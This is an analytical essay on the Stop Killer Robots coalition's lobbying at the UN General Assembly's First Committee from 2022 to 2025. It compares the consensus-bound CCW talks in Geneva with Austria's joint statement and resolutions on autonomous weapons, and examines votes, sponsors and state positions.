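# Stop Killer Robots at the UN General Assembly's First Committee, 2022 to 2025

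## Why the campaign looked beyond Geneva

Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of non-governmental organisations that campaigns for an international treaty on autonomous weapons systems. Human Rights Watch and six other groups founded it in October 2012 (Human Rights Watch, 2024). The coalition reported 190 member organisations in 67 countries in a 2022 statement to the UN (Stop Killer Robots, 2022), and over 270 in more than 70 countries by October 2025 (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). For most of its first decade it lobbied mainly in Geneva, where states discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. From 2022 it put growing effort into the UN General Assembly in New York, particularly the First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security. As of December 2026 neither forum has produced a treaty, so any assessment of how far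 the move helped has to rely on the wording of resolutions, the votes on them, and what states said in meetings.

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them on the basis of sensor data, without a further human decision. Whether a weapon fits this definition depends on how it is operating at the time. Russian forces reportedly used the KUB-BLA, a small drone that searches for a target and then explodes into it, in Ukraine in 2022. According to Stop Killer Robots' timeline, *The story so far*, an operator can direct the drone by video link, but it reportedly also has an onboard guidance system. The drone is an autonomous weapon if that system matches sensor readings to a target profile and attacks without human approval, but not if the operator is directing it. UN documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS,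 although Boulanin, in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), objects that lethality depends on how people use a weapon, not on its design.

The campaign's founders wanted a pre-emptive ban on "fully autonomous weapons". The coalition now asks for what diplomats call a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some systems and regulate the rest. In the version it put to the Geneva talks in 2021, which Human Rights Watch (2021) summarised, a treaty would ban systems that lack meaningful human control and systems that target people, and would regulate all others so that humans keep control of them. This was much closer than the original ban to where governments were heading. By 2022, Boulanin found, most states in Geneva could accept the two-tier approach as one possible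 way forward. They still disagreed about whether it should take the form of a legally binding instrument, a treaty or protocol that obliges the states that join it.

### How the two forums decide

The CCW is a framework treaty that applies two general rules of the laws of war, against indiscriminate attacks and against unnecessary suffering, to particular weapons through separate protocols. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) lists five, covering weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A Geneva treaty on autonomous weapons would be a sixth protocol. The convention has 128 parties. They began meeting on autonomous weapons in 2014 and have met in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) since 2017.

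In 2021, Human Rights Watch set out three steps for getting from those talks to a protocol. First, the GGE would recommend a mandate to negotiate. Second, a Review Conference, the periodic meeting where the parties can set such mandates, would adopt one, with or without the GGE's recommendation. Third, the parties would negotiate and adopt a text. Every step requires consensus, so any one of the 128 parties can block it by objecting. A UN legal opinion quoted in Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) defines consensus as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority".

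The mandate of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2023) requires the group to work by consensus as well as to adopt its report that way. A state that dislikes the idea of a treaty can therefore block progress before a draft exists by objecting to the agenda, a paragraph, or the number of meeting days. Agreement is still possible under this rule. In 1995 the parties pre-emptively adopted the protocol on blinding lasers, presumably because no state wanted the weapon enough to hold out for it.

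All 193 UN members can vote in the First Committee. One or more states submit a draft resolution, the committee approves it by majority, and the full Assembly then votes on whether to adopt it. A government can vote no but cannot block the text on its own. Assembly resolutions do not bind states, however. The Assembly can use them to request a report, convene talks or mandate treaty negotiations, but any resulting treaty binds only the states that join it.

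Two recent treaties went through the General Assembly by different routes. States negotiated the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international transfers of conventional arms, at UN conferences that worked by consensus. After Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked its adoption there in March 2013, its supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. The Assembly was involved in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons from the start. It mandated negotiations in a 2016 resolution, passed by 113 votes to 35 with 13 abstentions. After four weeks of talks in New York, states adopted the treaty in July 2017 by 122 votes to 1, with one abstention. The Netherlands cast the only vote against, and Human Rights Watch observes that under CCW rules that vote would have been enough to defeat the text.

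The nuclear treaty is the closer parallel to what the campaign wants, because a majority of states opened negotiations on it over the objections of powerful states. It is also a less comfortable precedent, because no nuclear-armed state has joined. Human Rights Watch argues that a strong treaty also influences states outside it, citing the United States, which never joined the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions and by 2021 had launched only one cluster munition strike since the convention's adoption. This is some evidence, but it concerns one country, whose restraint may have had other causes.

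### The stall in Geneva, 2021 to 2023

The campaign had treated the Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, as the CCW's last chance to show that it could produce rules. The GGE met from 2 to 8 December to prepare for it but could not agree on any recommendations, so its Belgian chair, Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, had to issue the draft report as a summary under his own name. At the conference, which opened the following week, most parties called for a legally binding instrument. *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* (Klare, 2022) reported that it closed on 17 December without a conclusive agreement. The parties told the GGE to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Boulanin adds that delegates had largely settled this mandate in informal private talks, and that its substance mostly repeated the old one. On the last day, Switzerland and 15 other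 states complained of abuse of the consensus practice, without naming anyone.

Accounts differ on who was to blame. The campaign's press release, *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails*, accused a minority of states, including the United States and Russia. Human Rights Watch adds Israel and the United Kingdom to the opponents of a binding protocol. Boulanin, writing about the GGE report that had failed just before the conference, singles out Russia, India and Cuba. Yet Cuba had told the First Committee in 2020 that it would go on advocating a protocol to ban these weapons, according to the statements collected in Stop Killer Robots' *75th UN Assembly* (2020). Evidently a state could obstruct a text in the GGE and still favour a treaty, so it is mostly right, but slightly too simple, to say that a few military powers held back everyone else.

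The next session, on 7–11 March 2022, began soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia refused to let formal work begin, arguing among other things that Western sanctions had kept its experts from flying directly to Geneva. The dispute took up two of the five days. The chair, Flávio Damico of Brazil, then made the session an informal meeting, so states could talk but their discussions had no formal standing. This change also ended the live stream. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Discussions at UN on Autonomous Weapon Systems Blocked by Russia* (2022), the campaign asked to keep the stream running and Damico agreed, but Russia blocked this too. The campaign concluded that the subject needed "a separate process with different rules of procedure".

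The July session shows the effect of the consensus rule more clearly, because by then states had moved closer together. Their ten written proposals differed on whether existing humanitarian law suffices, yet even the United States, which led a paper on voluntary good practices, acknowledged that its approach and the two-tier one did not necessarily exclude each other. Damico drafted a report with conclusions on both prohibitions and regulations. Stop Killer Robots' *Russia leads an assault on progress at UN discussions* (2022) recounts that at 17:15 on the final Friday, less than an hour before the formal close, Damico returned from private consultations with a new draft that had lost both sections. The meeting moved to a room without recording or interpreters, where Russia demanded that civil society leave. Damico refused, and many states, including the United States and the United Kingdom,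 sided with the campaigners. At 22:00 the parties accepted the text. Boulanin's independent account supports the main point that the group gave up the report's substance to get it adopted, and adds that the only recommendation it could agree on was to "intensify" consideration of the proposals in 2023.

Campaigners were able to stay in the room that night, but they had to leave a session in November. At the annual meeting of CCW parties, on 16–18 November 2022, states disagreed over whether the GGE should have 10 or 20 days in the coming year, with Russia wanting 10. When formal time ran out and the parties moved to an informal session, Russia again insisted that civil society leave. This time the chair gave way and asked them to go, according to Stop Killer Robots' *States adopt vacuous CCW report on killer robots* (2022). Some hours later the parties agreed on 10 days.

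The second expulsion came on the last night of the May 2023 session. Damico had circulated a draft that fell short of legal rules but had the support of 52 states. Selected delegations rewrote it in private through the Friday. When the meeting resumed that evening, Russia asked for representatives of civil society and the International Committee of the Red Cross to be excluded, and the chair ruled that they must leave. States adopted the report at about one in the morning. Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* (2023) reads the report's paragraph on prohibitions as saying only that states must not use autonomous weapons that are incapable of lawful use, and fairly calls this a tautology. The report did recognise a need for control over the weapons but did not specify what control requires. The account of both expulsions is the campaign's, and it had good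 reason to show the forum at its worst, but the evidence that the sessions achieved little does not depend on that account.

### The argument for another forum

In 2024 the campaign argued that states should discuss autonomous weapons in a forum "accessible to all and blockable by none". The Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can block it. The gain in access is clearer for states than for campaigners. More than sixty UN members are not parties to the CCW. They may attend the GGE but have no say in its decisions, whereas each has a vote in the Assembly. Human Rights Watch notes that during the nuclear ban negotiations, civil society could attend the plenary sessions but not the working groups where states negotiated the text. The campaign had just been excluded from two closed meetings in Geneva, and it could not count on better access in New York.

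Another argument for the Assembly was its broader subject matter. The CCW deals with armed conflict and the law that governs it, whereas the Assembly can consider human rights, proliferation and security together, as Human Rights Watch (2024) pointed out. This seems right, and it matters because police forces might buy these weapons. Fortune (2021) published a version of the argument that wrongly put civil wars outside the CCW's mandate too. Blanchard and Goussac state that the convention applies in all armed conflicts, international or not.

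In December 2021, just before the Review Conference, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published a paper comparing two alternatives to the CCW, the General Assembly and an independent process run by willing states. They preferred the independent process. States had used one to make the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, less than a year after Canada launched the talks, and the Convention on Cluster Munitions, in 15 months under Norway's lead. Substantive decisions in those negotiations needed no more than a two-thirds majority of participants, and in the end nobody called a vote. Civil society worked almost on a par with governments. In favour of the Assembly, the two organisations cited the UN's authority and a membership so wide that opponents would find the result harder to dismiss. Besides the closed working groups, they counted slowness against it: the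 nuclear ban talks were short, but it had taken years, and a preliminary working group, to reach them. They concluded that an independent process "may prove to be the most inclusive and efficient alternative".

*An Agenda for Action*, the follow-up from November 2022, left open whether to pursue an independent process or one under the General Assembly. It asked only for a process with a common purpose, majority voting, a deadline and wide participation. By mid-2024 the campaign had chosen the General Assembly, and Stop Killer Robots' *SKR Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary General* (2024) called a negotiating mandate from that body "the best opportunity to move forward". The reason may have been practical, since an independent process needs a government prepared to launch and lead it, as Canada and Norway did. A resolution needs a sponsor and a majority,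 and Austria had been willing to sponsor one since 2023. Several military powers, including France, India and the United States, still held that the CCW was the right forum.

The campaign had been going to the First Committee since 2013, when it held a briefing there with Switzerland, so it is slightly misleading to call all this a shift. Sixteen states raised the subject in the committee that year, 49 in 2018 and 37 in 2020. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019), as the coalition then called itself, addressed the committee in October 2019, and a month later, in Stop Killer Robots' *Alarm bells ring on killer robots* (2019), it was already urging states to find ways to act outside the CCW. But in October 2021 it was still using the First Committee to lobby about the CCW, asking states to agree to start negotiations in Geneva, at the coming Review Conference. The Assembly became a place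 where states might act themselves only after that conference failed, beginning with a joint statement by 70 states in October 2022.

The campaign also stayed involved in Geneva. In November 2024 Stop Killer Robots was still offering help to any state that wanted progress in the CCW, though it noted that the parties could not even agree on their rules of procedure. In September 2026 the campaign was counting the CCW parties in favour of negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The CCW parties held their Seventh Review Conference two months later, and Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

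## What the campaign lobbied for and what the texts said

Austria led four texts on autonomous weapons through the First Committee between 2022 and 2025, a joint statement and then three resolutions. Each year the campaign wanted states to start negotiating a legally binding instrument, but they agreed to less. The texts differ mainly in how much work states were willing to do in New York, which increased each year until 2024 and fell in 2025.

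### The joint statement of October 2022

Alexander Kmentt, the head of disarmament at the Austrian foreign ministry, delivered the *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* on 21 October 2022 on behalf of 70 states. Some of them wanted a treaty, while others, including the United States and the United Kingdom, had opposed one in Geneva. The signatories recognised the importance of working out a framework for these weapons, "including through internationally agreed rules and limits", but did not call for a treaty. The measures they listed were "principles, good practices, limitations and constraints", all of which a voluntary code of conduct could arguably supply.

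The signatories came close to endorsing the two-tier approach, which they listed among the points on which states had moved closer together in the Geneva talks. But their first tier covered only weapons that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law, which already prohibits their use. The statement includes neither of the bans the campaign had proposed, one on systems without meaningful human control and the other on systems that target people. The campaign called a similar paragraph a tautology when the GGE adopted it in May 2023, but its response to the October 2022 statement was more favourable. Stop Killer Robots' *70 states deliver joint statement on autonomous weapons systems* (2022) lists the combination of prohibitions and regulations among the statement's key elements and calls the states' joint action "an important building block" towards a treaty.

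The United Nations Association of the UK (UNA-UK), which hosts the coordinator of the British campaign, read even more into the statement. Its *UK joins states at the General Assembly calling for action* describes the statement's approach as based on "a legally binding prohibition", a phrase the signatories had not used. UNA-UK also reports that, before the statement, it and its campaign colleagues called on the British government to join, which the government did. The lobbyists' own account shows that they contacted the government, but not that they influenced its decision. Britain could sign without changing its position on a treaty, and several of its closest allies signed too.

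According to Article 36's *Ground-breaking UN joint statement on autonomous weapons* (2022), an analysis by a British group in the coalition, the politics around the statement mattered more than its detailed wording. Austria had drafted it for broad appeal. It left open whether the outcome should be a legal instrument and whether the CCW was the only way forward. This led NATO members to sign alongside treaty supporters, which the habits of the Geneva talks had discouraged. The analysis is persuasive up to a point, but the breadth of the group is hard to separate from the vagueness of the text, since states could sign together because signing committed them to so little.

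Members of the new grouping still wanted to discuss the issue in the GGE. Kimball (2022) reported in *U.S. Joins Call for Limits on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that France, the United Kingdom and the United States all supported the GGE's work in their own speeches to the committee that month. In the joint statement, the signatories asked the UN Secretary-General to urge progress "towards an outcome at the GGE". They also urged all states to "intensify consideration" of the issue, echoing the one recommendation the GGE had managed to agree on in July.

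Article 36 expected more to follow. It thought a meaningful formal outcome in the CCW was impossible, and pointed out that states could open treaty talks under a UN mandate or set up a process of their own. It concluded that "2023 should see states choose one or the other", but they chose neither. Its pessimism about the CCW proved more accurate. By the end of 2024, according to Article 36's *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons* (2024), states still ranged "from the cautious to the extremely resistant" about moving any discussions out of the CCW.

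### A deadline and a request for a report, 2023

Outside the UN, governments used stronger language. In February 2023 more than 30 Latin American countries endorsed the need to promote "the urgent negotiation of an international legally binding instrument" in the Belén Communiqué, produced by Costa Rica's regional conference. Fifteen Caribbean states endorsed their own declaration that September at a meeting in Trinidad and Tobago. SGI, a Buddhist organisation active in the campaign, reports that it and Stop Killer Robots co-organised that meeting with a Caribbean Community agency and the host country's attorney general (SGI 2024). This is the campaign's best-documented work with governments in these years, though helping to organise the meeting does not show who wrote the declaration. The Philippines held a conference in December 2023 and Sierra Leone held one in April 2024. At the end of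 that month Austria held an international conference in Vienna, where its foreign minister spoke of "the Oppenheimer moment of our generation", according to Arms Control Today's *Strong Support at Conference for ‘Killer Robot’ Regulation*.

In early October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, jointly appealed to states to negotiate a treaty by 2026, a deadline Guterres had first proposed in July. According to Human Rights Watch's *Protect Humanity from Killer Robots*, the proposed treaty would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict and place clear restrictions on all others. The campaign regularly cited the appeal afterwards.

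Austria introduced the first General Assembly resolution on the subject the following week. Catherine Connolly of Stop Killer Robots called it historic in Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor* (2023), a newsletter in which non-governmental organisations cover the session. The campaign's speech to the committee that week offered support to states committed to launching treaty negotiations. Guterres had also asked states for a treaty, but the resolution did not launch negotiations. It had two practical results, according to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023). States asked the Secretary-General to report on the views of governments and others about how to deal with the weapons, and they put the subject on the provisional agenda for the next year's session. The Assembly adopted the text as resolution 78/241 on 22 December.

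Stop Killer Robots acknowledged that the resolution "does not go far enough to call for negotiations", but highly valued the agenda item because it gave states another chance to act. This seems fair, since Austria returned in 2024 with a more ambitious text. Russia objected even to this modest resolution. Its delegate told the committee that the text was an attempt to undermine what states had built under the CCW, according to the United Nations (2023) record of the meeting.

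The committee debate also gives some support to the campaign's argument about access. Connolly noted that Haiti, Equatorial Guinea, Kiribati and Vanuatu, none of them a party to the CCW, had spoken about autonomous weapons, some for the first time. Kiribati wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems and systems that target people. Both the campaign and the Red Cross had asked for a ban on weapons that target people, so Kiribati could have taken the idea from either.

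### Two days in New York, 2024

In its speech to the First Committee in October 2024, the campaign called for negotiations on a treaty, which it said were more urgent than ever. It also asked every state to "Vote Against The Machine" by supporting Austria's second resolution, although that resolution contained no mandate to negotiate. The slogan was also the name of a series of street actions in cities including London, Tokyo, Buenos Aires, Soweto and New York, where campaigners set up a human-shaped cardboard figure covered in data, collected signatures for a petition and talked to passers-by. SGI, which took part in London and Tokyo, says the purpose was to show states that regulation had to catch up with technology. The actions reached members of the public, but there is no sign that they changed any government's vote.

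Of the four texts, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), resolution 79/62, gave New York the largest role. It scheduled two days of open informal consultations there in 2025 to consider the Secretary-General's report, and gave non-governmental organisations the right to participate fully, alongside states, the Red Cross, scientists and industry. This was a gain for the campaign, which had twice had to leave the room in Geneva. Stop Killer Robots' *First CCW meeting after UNGA resolution maintains status quo* (2024) reported that, only days after the First Committee approved the resolution, the GGE's chair held a meeting for CCW parties alone on the group's working draft, the "rolling text".

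States still tied the consultations closely to Geneva. The consultations were to take place "in full complementarity with" the GGE's mandate and, if possible, after one of the group's meetings, and the resolution invited the GGE's chair to brief them. The Assembly encouraged states outside the CCW to join it or attend as observers, and called on the GGE to finish its work as soon as possible, preferably by the end of 2025. Austria (2025) later described the New York discussion as "an important bridge" between the Assembly and the CCW, whereas the campaign had in mind a replacement forum.

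The text allowed participants to discuss matters that the GGE had not covered in detail. Its preamble affirmed that human rights law and international criminal law apply to autonomous weapons, going beyond the humanitarian law that the CCW concentrates on. The campaign had wanted this wider scope. On the treaty itself, however, the Assembly only noted the Secretary-General's "repeated calls" to conclude negotiations, which in UN drafting does not mean endorsing them.

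### Who weakened the 2024 text

In *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), published after the committee's vote on 5 November, Stop Killer Robots blamed "a small number of highly-militarised states" for demanding changes that significantly reduced the resolution's scope. It repeated this to the CCW parties the following week, adding that most of these states had "a vested interest in developing autonomous weapons" and that their efforts had prevented a mandate for negotiations that year.

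No version of the resolution earlier than the draft numbered L.77 seems to be public, so the first draft cannot be compared with the final text. The UN General Assembly library dates L.77 to 18 October 2024. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024) marks drafts that their sponsors reissued in revised form, and L.77 is not among them. The paragraph numbers that Russia and India cited when explaining their votes also match those of the adopted resolution. The tabled and adopted texts were therefore probably identical or nearly so, and any substantial cuts came earlier, while Austria was still consulting other governments. The United Nations' *Briefing on the First Committee Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) is the programme for a two-hour session in Geneva on 26 September, three weeks before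 the draft appeared, which left time for such changes.

The remaining evidence comes from people close to the process. Article 36 says the consultations ended up at two days "after a concerted push" by states opposed to discussions outside the CCW. Human Rights Watch, in *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024), blames a small number of states for the missing mandate to negotiate and names the United States as a vigorous opponent. Both organisations belong to the coalition, so neither is independent. Kmentt's account is more useful because he was a key figure in the work on the resolution. He told Klare (2024), in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, that he regretted both the two-day limit and the lack of a more explicit focus on regulation. Klare does not quote him as blaming anyone, but a diplomat who regrets the contents of his own resolution has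 probably had to compromise on it. It is reasonable to believe that the sponsors made concessions under pressure. The extent of those concessions is unclear, since none of these accounts mentions how many days Austria first proposed or says that any draft included a mandate to negotiate.

In the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), Russia accused the sponsors of trying to launch "a parallel discussion track" and said it saw no added value in the New York consultations. It also objected to the emphasis on human rights and ethics, and argued that autonomous weapons could outperform human operators and make fewer errors. India objected more narrowly, citing duplication of effort as its reason for abstaining on two of the paragraphs about the consultations (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, *India's Explanation of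 Vote*, 2024).

Yet Russia voted against the resolution and India abstained, so if Austria weakened the text to gain their support, it failed. The United States neither opposed the resolution nor abstained, and delivered an explanation of vote on behalf of a group of states. The concessions may therefore have served mainly to keep the support of the United States and some of its partners. This is an inference from how states voted, but it fits Human Rights Watch's account better than the view that Russia was the main obstacle.

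The campaign said the episode showed why states needed a forum that nobody could block. That is an odd lesson, because the First Committee is such a forum. The sponsors could have put a negotiating mandate to the vote, as supporters of the nuclear ban did in 2016, and accepted a smaller majority, but they evidently preferred a wider one. Article 36 makes part of the case for that preference when it says that an effective treaty needs the participation of states with military interests in these weapons. Moving to New York removed the veto, but sponsors who wanted a wide majority still had a reason to compromise with the states that would have used it. The campaign is probably right about the pressure, but its charge leaves out the sponsors' decision to yield.

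### Back towards Geneva, 2025

The third resolution, by contrast, was scaled back. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the draft that Austria and its co-sponsors submitted on 14 October 2025, has four operative paragraphs (the numbered ones in which the Assembly decides or requests something), compared with twelve in the 2024 resolution. It does not provide for another round of consultations. It only encourages states to "conduct further exchanges", without specifying a place, date or format.

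Several smaller changes point the same way. The 2025 draft dropped the 2024 resolution's passages reaffirming the Assembly's role in international peace and security and its "near universal membership", and acknowledging the regional conferences. The sponsors praised the GGE's rolling text as "a significant milestone" and called for more states to join the CCW. The 2024 resolution had noted Guterres's calls to "urgently conclude" negotiations, while the new draft noted his calls to "commence" them, which was more realistic with 2026 less than three months away. It also noted his remark that the work in the CCW was moving in the right direction.

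The 2025 text is stronger on one point. Earlier texts mentioned negotiations only in the preamble, as something the Secretary-General wanted. In 2025 the Assembly itself called on the CCW parties to work towards completing "the set of elements for an instrument", "with a view to future negotiations", and campaigners could quote this call in Geneva. The wording is still cautious. It sets no date and does not specify that the instrument must be legally binding, a question that the GGE's own mandate deliberately leaves open. It also left the next step to the CCW, where Russia refused to take that step a year later.

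In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), Stop Killer Robots repeated the phrase "extremely disappointing" from the year before and regretted the lack of further consultations. This time it did not accuse any states of cutting down the text. It described the resolution as an attempt to support the GGE in Geneva without prejudging the outcome, and said, "All eyes must now turn to the remaining sessions of the GGE". It said states should commit at the Review Conference to starting negotiations immediately "with all those who are willing to do so". The CCW's consensus rule does not allow negotiations among only the willing states, so the campaign was presumably keeping open the independent process that Human Rights Watch had preferred in 2021.

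## What the votes and the count of state positions show

At least 152 states voted for each of Austria's three resolutions, and no more than six voted against any of them. Stop Killer Robots put the number of yes votes in its headlines, and in 2023 and 2024 it described the states in favour as voting "against the machine". The votes show that very few governments were prepared to oppose a UN discussion of autonomous weapons. They are much weaker evidence of support for a treaty, since none of the resolutions opened negotiations on one.

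| Resolution | Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 | First Committee, 1 November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
| 78/241 | General Assembly, 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | 26 |
| 79/62 | First Committee, 5 November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | 16 |
| 79/62 | General Assembly, 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | 9 |
| 80/57 | First Committee, 6 November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | 24 |
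| 80/57 | General Assembly, 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | 16 |

The last column gives the number remaining out of the UN's 193 members. In October 2026 the committee approved a further resolution with 163 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

The number of yes votes rises and falls mainly with attendance. In all six votes in the table, yes votes made up between 90 and 93 per cent of the votes recorded. In 2023, they fell from 164 in the First Committee to 152 in the General Assembly, mostly because ten fewer states voted. Votes against and abstentions together rose by only two. The Assembly voted three days before Christmas, which may explain the absences.

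In 2024 the resolution received 161 yes votes in committee and 166 in the Assembly. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the five additional yes votes as Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada. All but Grenada had voted yes in committee the year before, so those four had probably just missed the 2024 committee vote. Absences like these also make the fall in committee yes votes, from 164 in 2023 to 161 in 2024 and 156 in 2025, weak evidence that support was eroding. Twenty-four members did not vote in committee in November 2025, and less than a month later the same text got 164 yes votes in the Assembly.

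### How the military powers voted

The roll call in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023) shows that Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against the first resolution. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained. When the Assembly voted on the second resolution in December 2024, only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). India moved from a no to an abstention. China and Israel again did not vote against, and the United States, which had voted yes in 2023, neither opposed the second resolution nor abstained.

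Opposition grew in 2025, but only to five states in the committee and six in the Assembly. The United States was very probably one of them. On the day of the committee vote, it opposed two other resolutions on military uses of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. One of these concerned AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons. When the Assembly voted on it, the United States, Israel, Russia and North Korea were among the nine states against, according to a United Nations press report. If the United States also voted against the resolution on autonomous weapons, any concessions Austria made in 2024 to keep American support secured it for only a year.

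### Votes on single paragraphs

Before voting on the 2023 resolution as a whole, the committee voted separately on 11 of its paragraphs. It kept all of them easily, but these votes show objections that the final total does not. The request for a report from the Secretary-General passed by 150 votes to none, with 16 abstentions. Russia and India abstained on that request, though both voted against the resolution. Russia voted against the next two paragraphs, which invited views from civil society and other organisations and put the subject on the following year's agenda, apparently because it objected more to a continuing role for the Assembly than to a report.

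South Africa also abstained on the paragraph on the report, though it had warned in 2021 against an instrument that was merely political. Its delegate said that the report would be costly, that the CCW parties had already given their views, and that states should respect the integrity of the Geneva talks. South Africa then voted for the resolution as a whole, as did Congo, Lesotho and Namibia, which had abstained on the same paragraph. The United Arab Emirates voted for the paragraph but abstained on the resolution as a whole. Niger abstained on all 11 paragraphs and then voted against the resolution.

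The paragraph that met the most opposition was in the preamble and brought in human rights. The campaign had wanted to go to the Assembly partly because the Assembly could consider them, but Belarus, India, Mali, North Korea and Russia rejected that wider subject matter and voted against the paragraph. Iran abstained, though it objected that human rights were inappropriate in any First Committee text.

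### The loss of NATO sponsors

Sponsoring a resolution takes slightly more commitment than voting for it. Counting Austria, the campaign lists 43 sponsors for 2023, 27 for 2024 and 31 for 2025. These figures may be a little low, because states can add their names until just before the vote. In a United Nations transcript from 2025, the committee's secretary invites states that still want to sponsor to press a button.

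The make-up of the sponsor lists changed more than their length. Fifteen NATO members sponsored the 2023 resolution, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. In 2024 only Belgium, Croatia and Norway did so, and in 2025 only Belgium. Many of these governments did not want the talks in New York that the 2024 text scheduled. That cannot be the whole explanation for the drop, because the 2025 text scheduled none and they still did not return as sponsors. Brazil became a sponsor in 2024, and Colombia, Cuba, Tonga, Vanuatu and Venezuela followed in 2025.

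Judging by the sponsor lists, the alliance of NATO members and treaty supporters behind the 2022 joint statement lasted about a year. Given the size of the majorities, most of the NATO members presumably kept voting yes, but they were no longer willing to sponsor the text.

### The case for staying in Geneva

In November 2023, most delegations that discussed the choice of forum in their explanations of vote (recorded statements of why they voted as they did) defended the CCW, and many of them had voted yes. The United States, which voted yes, called the CCW "a uniquely appropriate forum" because diplomats, soldiers, lawyers and technical specialists all contribute to it. Poland, which also voted yes, said that other forums often lack this capacity and neglect the balance between humanitarian concerns and military necessity. India complained of duplicated effort, and China thought that new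 discussions in the Assembly would harm the existing ones. Russia argued that all the key states developing these weapons already take part in the GGE, which works by consensus.

The expertise is real, but governments could send the same experts to New York. The military powers are also UN members, so a move would not exclude them, though they would lose the veto. A stronger version of Russia's argument is that these states might all stay out of a treaty adopted over their objections, as they did with the nuclear ban. That is a serious concern for anyone who wants a treaty to restrain the main producers. It is less persuasive from Russia, which told the committee in the same speech that it opposed any legally binding instrument.

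Several states objected to the timing instead. The United States said the time was not right to begin negotiating a treaty and that states first had to clarify how existing humanitarian law applies. It wanted to do this through draft articles it had submitted to the GGE in March 2023 with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom. China said it supported negotiating a treaty to prohibit fully autonomous weapons "when the conditions are right", once states had agreed on matters such as the definition. China, India and Israel also objected that the resolution was not limited strictly to "lethal" weapons.

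States can reasonably want to know what a treaty would cover before negotiating it, but any party to this forum can withhold agreement. Requiring an agreed definition first therefore lets a single state postpone negotiations indefinitely. Türkiye, which also wanted a definition first, conceded that years of debate had not produced one. States could instead settle the definition while negotiating, as they did for cluster munitions.

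In the bluntest reply, Egypt called progress in the GGE minimal and blamed the "continued misguided belief by some States" that they could keep absolute dominance in this technology. Egypt said this belief led them to resist any treaty that applied equally to all. It wanted rules developed under the UN, which it considered the most inclusive platform. Indonesia said the resolution would bring states outside the CCW into the dialogue.

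Brazil voted yes because the GGE "might benefit from fresher views coming from a wider audience", but advised waiting for the CCW's meeting later that month before deciding what to do next. It also defended the GGE, with its delegate saying that observer states and non-governmental organisations play an active part in the group in practice. About six months earlier, the GGE's Brazilian chair had ordered those organisations out on the last night of the May session.

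States divided differently over the forum than over a treaty. Argentina and Pakistan voted yes and wanted binding rules, but in the form of a new CCW protocol. A state could therefore prefer Geneva because it wanted to avoid a treaty or because it thought a treaty should be negotiated there. The sponsors had tried to accommodate this preference before the vote. Türkiye thanked them for amendments that emphasised the CCW's role, but abstained because it still saw a risk of a competing process.

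### Counting treaty supporters

Because the votes do not measure support for a treaty, journalists and campaigners usually rely on a separate count by Automated Decision Research, the research and monitoring team of Stop Killer Robots. The campaign created the team in 2021 and launched it in 2022 to track which states support a legally binding instrument, monitor weapons with autonomous features, and study automated decision-making in war and elsewhere. The most widely quoted figure for treaty support therefore comes from an organisation that lobbies to increase that support. This makes the counting method important, but it is not a reason to dismiss the figure.

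The team uses governments' individual and joint statements to sort states into those that support a treaty, those that do not, and those that have not declared a position. A state counts as a supporter if it expresses general support for a legally binding instrument, even if it does not say what the treaty should prohibit, where states should negotiate it or how soon. The campaign's earlier lists, which counted calls for a ban, also grouped different positions together. Stop Killer Robots (2018) included China among 28 supporters but explained in a footnote that China wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons, not their development or production.

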